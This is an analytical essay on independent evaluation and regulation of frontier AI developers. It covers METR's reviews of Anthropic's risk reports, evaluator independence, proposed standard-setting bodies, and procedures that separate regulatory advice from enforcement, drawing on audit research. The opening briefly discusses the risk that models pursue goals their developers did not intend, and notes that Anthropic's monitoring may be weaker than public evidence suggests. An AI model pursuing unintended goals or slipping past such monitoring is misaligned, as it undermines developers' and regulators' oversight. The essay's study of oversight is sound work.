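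Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers did not intend) was low in July 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples missing from the public version.

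The review is harsh. If the models are safe mainly because they lack ability, that reason for confidence will disappear as they improve. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes after hearing from the company but did not change their conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of Anthropic's formal governance, had not asked for an outside review, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

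Even so, METR was judging Anthropic's evidence rather than its own template. To condemn the template, METR would have to say that letting developers write their own thresholds and protections had been a mistake. It has also agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion in its first review, in October 2025, and in both of its reviews in autumn 2026. It may have been right each time, since the models may have posed little risk. To find out whether METR's history makes it lenient, we would need a second reviewer with the same documents and no part in the 2023 proposal.

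In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe through automating research. But it disagreed with Anthropic about the company's early warning threshold, which METR thought the models had plausibly already crossed. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and added that the overall speedup might plausibly have exceeded two. METR used the private figures to calculate that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, as Brinsa describes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Although 1.97 is less than two, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more, a criticism that an outsider with only the public report could not have made.

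METR also handles its own influence on a text in a useful way. It wrote two reviews of Anthropic's February report on automated research and recommended the original, because that one covered the report as METR had first received it. Readers can therefore still learn about a weakness even if the company fixes it after an evaluator points it out.

### What evaluators may see and say

METR's access has improved quickly. In early 2026 it ran a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act without permission. Except where METR noted otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The October review relied on Anthropic's internal report alone. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team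 access similar to an employee's.

Six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices, and the company can't veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still require them to remove some sensitive findings.

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw far more than before, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Readers got METR's main conclusions about risk without most of the evidence for them. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable worry, especially for a company that wants the industry to slow down, but the redactions also protect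 Anthropic's lead.

METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Senator Rockefeller, with his sealed envelope, had no comparable arrangement. Readers of METR's assessment know roughly where the gaps are, but not whether METR interpreted the hidden evidence well, and METR acknowledged that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

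Working in a company's offices every day could also lead evaluators to adopt its outlook. Some of METR's critics think it already shares that outlook. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), SE Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a building that also hosts some of them. Accountants have to decline audits over weaker ties than these. SE Gyges adds that METR told the press it had about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands.

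METR takes no money from the leading developers, but it does accept free use of their models. SE Gyges considers this a form of payment, because the companies sell that access. That seems exaggerated, since an evaluator must use a model to test it and would never resell the access. METR's indirect link to Anthropic through its donors is harder to assess. METR received $10 million from a programme at RAND, a research organisation. The money came from Coefficient Giving, a funder whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. SE Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR, but admits having no proof.

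The critique's best point is that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator. If Anthropic told METR's staff to leave, they could publish a complaint, which might embarrass the company, but they would lose access to the next model.

Some White House officials and AI executives also think that evaluators are too close to the companies, Curi reports. One of the lead outside investigators of OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation after the investigation ended. Critics of METR also point to its links with effective altruism, a movement in which many people fear that AI could cause a catastrophe. If METR's staff share that fear, it should make them harsher on developers, whereas friendship with developers should make them more lenient. A list of ties doesn't show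 which influence is stronger, and the October review is better evidence about METR.

Anthropic says it is also working with evaluators at SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face. Anthropic thinks evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic, but it has a business relationship to protect, because the two have been commercial partners since 2025.

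### Who should write the standard?

Under all these arrangements, developers still mostly decide how safe their systems must be. Several proposals would change this, and they differ most in who would write the standard and who could punish a developer for not meeting it.

| Proposal | Who writes the standard? | Who checks? | Who can punish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry-funded self-regulator | A body that developers pay for, under federal supervision | The same body | The same body or its federal supervisor |
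| Independent standards board | Full-time experts who have left the industry | Outside auditors | Any government that adopts the standard |
| Licensed private regulators | The government sets goals, and each private regulator writes detailed rules | The regulator a developer hires | That regulator, while the government can revoke its licence |
| Bills in Congress | Depends on the bill; one sets no binding standards | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | The regulator, which could block dangerous models |

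In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an AI testing body based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). American brokerage firms fund FINRA, which writes rules for brokers, inspects them and can fine or ban them, under the supervision of a federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The AI body would test models for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities up to thirty days before release. Developers would take part voluntarily at first, and later as a condition of releasing models in the United States. The Council on Foreign Relations says that within days Bloomberg reported the White House was considering a similar plan.

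FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, so its budget doesn't depend much on any one of them. If six AI developers shared the cost of a new body equally, each would pay a sixth of its budget. While membership was voluntary, a developer unhappy with a harsh result could leave and take that money with it. The body would probably be weakest in its first years, when it was writing the standards everyone would later have to follow.

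The Council on Foreign Relations' article compares industry funding to the way credit-rating agencies were funded before the 2008 crisis. FINRA tries to limit the problem by having more public governors than industry ones, but the public governors' interests can shift over time. The article proposes separating three jobs. Only non-industry money would pay for deciding what "safe" and "tested" mean, developers could pay for shared testing tools, and evaluation would be a separate function. This would reduce reliance on developers' money more than reliance on their information. The article notes that expertise has increasingly moved into private companies, so even a standard-setter with no industry funding would have to learn much of what it knows from developers.

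Gadinis also wants to separate writing the standard from checking it, and takes accounting as the model. The profession's own bodies set up an international standards committee in 1973, and it remained an insiders' group for a quarter of a century. It changed only when the SEC refused to recognise its rules unless it did. Since 2001 its successor board has had full-time members who gave up their jobs at firms and draw salaries from a foundation they don't control. Since 2009 a group of securities regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board, but not its decisions. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

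An AI version would write requirements, and separate auditors would check whether developers met them. When Gadinis wrote in September, California had just registered such auditors, but they had no common standard to apply. Gadinis prefers a board to a government agency because of the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Since then, in Gadinis's account, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve has answered to the president, who could fire an AI regulator for being too strict or not strict enough.

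The history of accounting doesn't quite support leaving the government out, since the committee became independent because a powerful regulator insisted. Independence also took 28 years, and AI developers' frameworks change much faster. Separating the board from the auditors still wouldn't settle who chooses and pays the auditors, which could matter just as much.

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, proposes a market in regulation instead. The government would set goals, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and license private companies to work out how to meet them. Every developer, including Anthropic, which Clark co-founded, would have to hire one of these regulators. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, but a developer would be tempted to hire the most lenient one. To prevent this, the government would have to measure results and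 revoke the licences of regulators whose clients did badly. That might work for common harms such as fraud, but it would not work well for catastrophes, because a lenient regulator could keep its licence for years before one happened.

Members of Congress have made three major proposals for a regulator inside the Commerce Department, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None had become law by early December. All three would set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require the government to approve an advanced model before release, making the regulator responsible for each decision. Separately, according to Gadinis, Senator John Thune wants an office that could block a release, and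 Senator Bernie Sanders wants a pause until a new cabinet agency exists.

Anthropic has drafted its own bill, which leaked in the autumn. Mowshowitz describes it as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. It would have overridden significant parts of state law, and Calvin argued that it also set an enormously high bar for the federal government to block a model. A regulated company has a conflict of interest when it drafts the law on when officials may stop it. But by Carpenter and Moss's definition, this would be capture only if the company's draft led Congress to pass a law that was worse for the public, and the leak gave critics a chance to object before that could happen.

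The third proposal before Congress, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and let the government limit how fast models' capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The evaluators would have a right to the access that METR now has only with developers' permission, and a developer could not remove them because it disliked their findings. Because they would work every day with the people they were checking, Congress might want to rotate them between companies, as some agencies rotate inspectors, though each evaluator would then have to learn an unfamiliar model.

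## Which procedures protect enforcement from earlier advice?

AI developers will probably ask the people who enforce a standard for advice, no matter who writes it. That advice can weaken enforcement through five mechanisms: trust in one's own work, attachment to an earlier opinion, legal expectations, the influence of a company's draft, and shared blame. No single procedure deals with all five, and some help with one but make another worse.

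| Procedure | What it mainly guards against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Different people advise and judge | Trust in one's own work; attachment to an earlier opinion | The office needs more experts |
| The office records and publishes contacts | Hidden influence; disputes over who said what | Firms may ask for less advice |
| The office states that advice doesn't bind it | Legal expectations | Advice is worth less to the firm |
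| Staff rotate between firms | Familiarity with one firm | Lost knowledge |
| An outsider attends or reviews | A shared outlook; gaps in the draft | More people learn dangerous details |
| Someone other than the firm chooses and pays the auditor | Dependence on the firm's money | Someone must run and fund the scheme |
| The office re-examines the standard on a fixed date | Shared blame; outdated rules | Firms get another chance to lobby |

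### Separating advisers from judges

The European Ombudsman asked EMA to separate the people who give advice from those who later judge the case, and the best support for this comes from research on hiring. But that research also suggests that giving the case to someone new may not help much if that person knows what the adviser recommended. To reduce this problem, the new reviewer could read the framework and the test results and write down a provisional view before opening the record of the advice.

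Separating advisers from judges within one office also does little about shared blame, because a judge who finds that a colleague gave bad advice embarrasses their employer. A judge from another organisation wouldn't have to worry about this but would probably know less about the company.

The usual objection is that there are too few experts. Suppose an office has ten specialists, and two of them comment on a developer's framework each year. After an accident, its inquiry needs three specialists who have not advised that developer. The table shows how many would still be eligible.

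| Years of advice so far | Same two advisers every year | Two new advisers every year | Two new advisers every year, barred for two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 8 | 2 | 6 |

The office can easily keep advice separate from enforcement if the same two people always give the advice, but they may grow close to the developer. If it changes its advisers every year to prevent this, and permanently bars former advisers from enforcement, it can't staff an inquiry after four years. Barring them for only two years solves the problem if that is long enough for people to lose their attachment to the advice they gave, but nobody seems to have tested whether it is.

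If only two of the ten people understand biological weapons and both comment on the framework, none of the other eight can judge that part of it. The office should let one of the two comment and keep the other out of the discussion. If it has only one such expert, it could borrow another from a foreign institute, or let its own expert give evidence to the inquiry but not vote.

The bar can apply to one developer at a time, so that someone who advised one company can still judge its rivals. Mehta proposes a similar rule for the groups that would respond to reports of dangerous AI capabilities. The developers' technical staff could take turns serving on these groups but would have to step aside in some cases. Barring officials from judging only the companies they advised works less well if the office gives every company the same advice. An official who told one developer that 20% was a safe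 threshold has a reason to defend that figure when a competitor uses it. And if all ten specialists agree on the advice at a staff meeting, the office has no independent judge left, even if it rotates their assignments.

### Keeping records and reserving the right to change one's mind

A written record of the regulator's advice limits what either side can later claim about it. The regulator should write the record, because a company's notes may leave out the regulator's objections. It should include the company's first draft, the advice, the reasons for it, and any disagreement among staff. Gaps in the FDA's file on aducanumab made it harder to investigate what happened, but better records might not have changed the decision to approve the drug.

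Publishing a regulator's advice lets outsiders check whether its later rulings are consistent with that advice. But publication can also make officials more reluctant to rule against a threshold they approved, so it works best when someone who didn't give the advice makes the ruling.

The drug companies' objection, that publicity would discourage requests for advice, may be even stronger for AI. A drug company has a strong reason to find out what the regulator wants because it needs the regulator's approval, whereas an AI developer that needs nobody's approval can keep its draft to itself. It might do so if it expected journalists to read that it had first proposed a 50% threshold, though that prospect might instead lead it to propose a better figure.

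Delaying publication should help. The overseer could publish the record of its advice after the model's release, without commercial secrets or anything that would help someone build a weapon. Researchers could check whether drug companies asked for less advice after EMA agreed to publish a log of it. Mehta would require officials to disclose private meetings with AI developers, which would reveal less than publishing the advice but still show who had access.

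A regulator can more easily limit the legal expectations its advice creates by stating in every letter that the advice comes from staff and does not bind the regulator. In the EU, this makes it hard for a company to argue that it received an unconditional assurance. In the United States, the letter could also warn that officials may later read the rule more strictly, which makes it harder for the company to challenge a fine by arguing that it lacked notice.

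Advice is of little use to a developer if the regulator can change its mind for any reason. The FDA's special protocol assessments offer a compromise, because the agency needs a substantial scientific reason to abandon them. An AI regulator could go further. It could promise not to fine a developer for following written advice while that advice stood, but keep the right to demand changes as soon as it had new evidence or found a mistake in its own reasoning. This would be fair to the developer without leaving a bad threshold in place, but it would not help if an official still sincerely believed in the old advice.

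### Changing who chooses and pays the auditor

The strongest evidence for any of these procedures comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there that could cause heavy pollution have had to submit a yearly audit, and the plants in this study hired and paid private firms to do it. Under the rules, an audit firm could lose its licence for false reports and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while proper measurements at a typical textile factory would have cost an auditor about 40,000, so many auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

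For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system for two years. The test covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to have such an audit. They randomly assigned 233 to the new system and left the other 240 in the old one.

The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant in the new system and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings. In the second year, the researchers linked pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

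Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants in the old system and found that 29% of the auditors' readings there falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. Many of the false figures were just below the limit, where they would look plausible. For airborne particles, 73% of the auditors' readings were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings.

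The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported fewer readings as within the limit under the new one. This suggests that the drop came from the incentives and not just from more honest firms joining the new system.

About six months after the last audits, pollution at plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Most of the improvement was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Honest reports seem to have reduced pollution only where the regulator was likely to act on them. It seldom took its most severe measures, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, over a small breach, but it usually did when a reading was more than ten times the limit.

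Duflo and colleagues put the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and, much more tentatively, the benefits at $7,300. They changed several things at once, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus mattered, but it began at the same time for every plant in the new system. They also warn that the effect could fade if the colleges started colluding with the auditors.

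In a much larger study, *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at factories that supply international companies. They also found that it mattered who paid, with auditors reporting fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when the buyer did. This wasn't an experiment, so factories that paid for their own audits may have differed in other ways.

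The Gujarat auditors also advised plants on how to control pollution, under both systems. This evidently didn't stop them from reporting honestly once their pay no longer depended on the plant. But they advised on equipment and practices and didn't help set the legal limit, and the experiment had no comparison group of auditors who gave no advice. It is therefore strong evidence about financial dependence but weak evidence about self-review.

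An AI regulator could copy most of this system. It could collect a fee from each developer, assign an evaluator, and pay another evaluator to repeat some of the tests. Few organisations can test a frontier model, so assigning evaluators at random would matter less than it did in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms took part in the first year. An evaluator also needs much longer to understand a developer than an auditor needs to sample a factory's wastewater. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where getting to know a client is costly.

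Repeat tests can show that a model succeeded in 35% of trials when the developer reported 28%, but not whether 30% was an acceptable limit. The Gujarat system therefore protects checks on compliance with a standard much better than judgements about whether the standard is adequate.

### Bringing in a second examiner

Someone from outside the office can review its judgement. American bank supervision is a good test of how much the choice of examiner matters. State and federal examiners take turns inspecting many state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months, and whose turn it is depends on the timetable rather than the bank's health. Both sets of examiners apply the same rules and rate the bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

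*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used the rotation between federal and state examiners to compare 45,102 ratings of 6,626 banks from 1996 to 2010. On average, federal examiners rated the same bank 0.095 points worse than state examiners did, equivalent to marking down about one bank in ten by a full point. Federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades, while state examiners made 55% of the upgrades. The gap was widest in the management score, which probably leaves examiners the most discretion.

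A tougher rating isn't always more accurate, but some evidence suggests that the state examiners were too lenient. The gap between federal and state ratings was larger in states where more banks failed. Banks were also more likely to become "problem banks" later if federal examiners had rated them much worse than state examiners had. This second result is less convincing because the same examiners gave the ratings of 4 or 5 that define a problem bank.

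Agarwal and colleagues found that state examiners were especially lenient when local unemployment was high, perhaps because they wanted to protect jobs and lending. They found no sign that hopes of a job in finance made examiners lenient. The gap was smaller in states where more examiners went on to such jobs, which the researchers took as a sign of better examiners. State authorities also license these banks, so a bad rating might reflect poorly on their decision to grant the licence, but the researchers didn't test this.

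The study shows that two overseers can apply the same rules differently even if neither has advised the firm. An AI regulator that also wants its country's developers to succeed may be lenient for that reason. Separating the staff who advise developers from those who judge them wouldn't help, so the regulator would need a reviewer who doesn't share its interest in their success.

Alternating between examiners is a poor substitute for having the tougher one every year. Federal examiners had inspected these banks every time until the rotation began. The banks' ratings then improved relative to those of similar banks outside the scheme, and the researchers concluded that supervision had become more lenient. Some banks also seem to have started adjusting their accounts in the six months before federal examiners were due. A second examiner of AI developers should therefore arrive at unpredictable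 times, and the regular examiner should have to answer a bad finding in writing before cancelling it.

An outsider could also attend the advice meetings, as tripartism would allow. They might notice that the draft omits a risk or that the officials have begun to talk like the company's staff. The case for this is still mostly theoretical. Each extra person could leak dangerous details, so the outsider would need security clearance. An outsider who accepts the 30% figure during the meeting would also have an opinion to defend, so someone else should do the later review.

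### Rotating staff without losing what they know

Some of the best evidence for rotation comes from the FDA's inspections of medical device factories. *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) examined whether a plant's inspection results predicted later recalls of its products. The study covered 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls over seven years, according to INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations*. The results were highly predictive only on an investigator's first visit to a plant. After the same investigator's second visit, the risk of a recall was 21% higher. Citeline's *BFFs With FDA?* puts the increase after the third visit at 57%.

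Perhaps investigators stop noticing problems they have seen before, or become friendly with the managers. But the FDA may also have chosen to send the same investigator back, for instance to a difficult plant that the investigator already knew. Short and colleagues found a similar pattern in supplier factories, where teams reported fewer violations if one of their members had audited the factory before.

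Rotation also loses knowledge of each company, which can do real harm, as the studies of loan officers showed. That knowledge is separate from general experience in the job. Short and colleagues found that teams with less auditing experience or training reported fewer violations. Agarwal and colleagues found that states with more experienced examiners were closer to the federal standard. These results suggest moving experienced people between companies while keeping them in the profession.

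An AI regulator could assign each examiner to one developer for two or three years, with a few months' overlap between the examiner and their successor. The overlap preserves knowledge, but it also lets the old examiner pass on their opinions, so the newcomer should inspect something alone, such as the test records for one model, before the two compare notes. Rotation does not remove financial dependence. Auditors in Gujarat invented readings even though a three-year limit was already in force.

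### Re-examining the standard on a fixed date

An official who wants to reopen a rule usually has to explain what was wrong with it. If the law requires a review every year or two, nobody has to admit a mistake to start one. A fixed review date therefore helps when officials would share the blame for a flawed rule. It also helps when they are attached to their earlier opinion, provided new people do the review.

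Mehta proposes reviewing the rules for what developers must report at least once a year, with a faster procedure for new kinds of risk. Mehta also proposes that the regulator's powers expire unless the legislature renews them, mainly to stop a government from abusing them. These proposals are based on analogies with banking and other fields, and nobody has tested them on AI developers. The nearest evidence is the European Central Bank's review of banks' risk models, but the supervisor and its standards had also changed, so we can't tell from the review how much a fixed date would achieve by itself.

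A scheduled review can become a formality if staff start by asking whether the existing text needs to change. They would do better to list the risks and choose a threshold before looking at the old one. Companies may also use each review to lobby for laxer rules. To make that harder, the regulator could require the same quality of evidence for raising a threshold as for lowering it.

### The 30% threshold again

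The table shows the invented case again with all these procedures in place, assuming the overseer is a regulator and the law requires an "adequate" threshold. "Direct" means researchers have measured the procedure's effect on real audits or inspections. None of the studies covers AI.

| Stage | What happens now | Evidence for the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Before reading the draft | Two advisers list the risks and write down a threshold of 5% | Analogy with laboratory studies of anchoring and incomplete lists |
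| First comment | They see the developer's 50%, but recommend 5% and a limit on repeated attempts. Their letter says that the advice doesn't bind the regulator | Court rulings on the legal effect; analogy for the effect on enforcement |
| Meeting | The regulator writes the minutes, and an outside expert with security clearance attends | Analogy with drug approval for the minutes; theory for the outsider |
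| Final framework | The developer chooses 30% without a limit on attempts and gives its reasons in writing | Analogy with drug approval |
| Before release | The model scores 28%. A tester chosen and paid by the regulator repeats the trials and gets 29% | Direct, from Gujarat, but only for a package of changes |
| After release | The regulator publishes the exchange without the dangerous details | Analogy with medicines |
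| Inquiry | Three experienced people who have never dealt with this developer investigate the harm | Direct for avoiding repeat inspectors; analogy for excluding former advisers |
| Review of the standard | The harm triggers an early review of every developer's threshold | Analogy with the review of banks' models |

The harm still happens, because the developer was free to reject the advice and the regulator let the release go ahead. The independent test shows that the developer followed its own rule, so the inquiry can settle compliance quickly and focus on whether the rule was adequate.

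The inquiry's members review the framework and the test records before they read the advice. They calculate that someone who made ten independent attempts with this model would succeed at least once about 96% of the time, and they write down that the framework needed a limit on attempts. Then they read the record of the advice and find that the advisers had asked for one. Because of that record, the developer can't claim that the regulator approved the 30% threshold, and the members don't have to rely on anyone's memory.

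The record is also awkward for the regulator, because its staff had asked for 5% and it did nothing when the developer chose 30%. The regulator may want the inquiry to describe the law as unclear or the harm as unforeseeable. So the inquiry's three members should be able to publish their report without the regulator's approval, and ideally at least one of them should work outside the regulator.

These procedures would matter even more if the advisers had recommended the 30% threshold and the developer had accepted it. The advisers would then have a strong reason to defend the figure, but the inquiry's members could call it inadequate without contradicting themselves. As promised in its letters, the regulator wouldn't fine the developer for following its advice, but it could require a lower threshold and a limit on attempts before the developer released another model.
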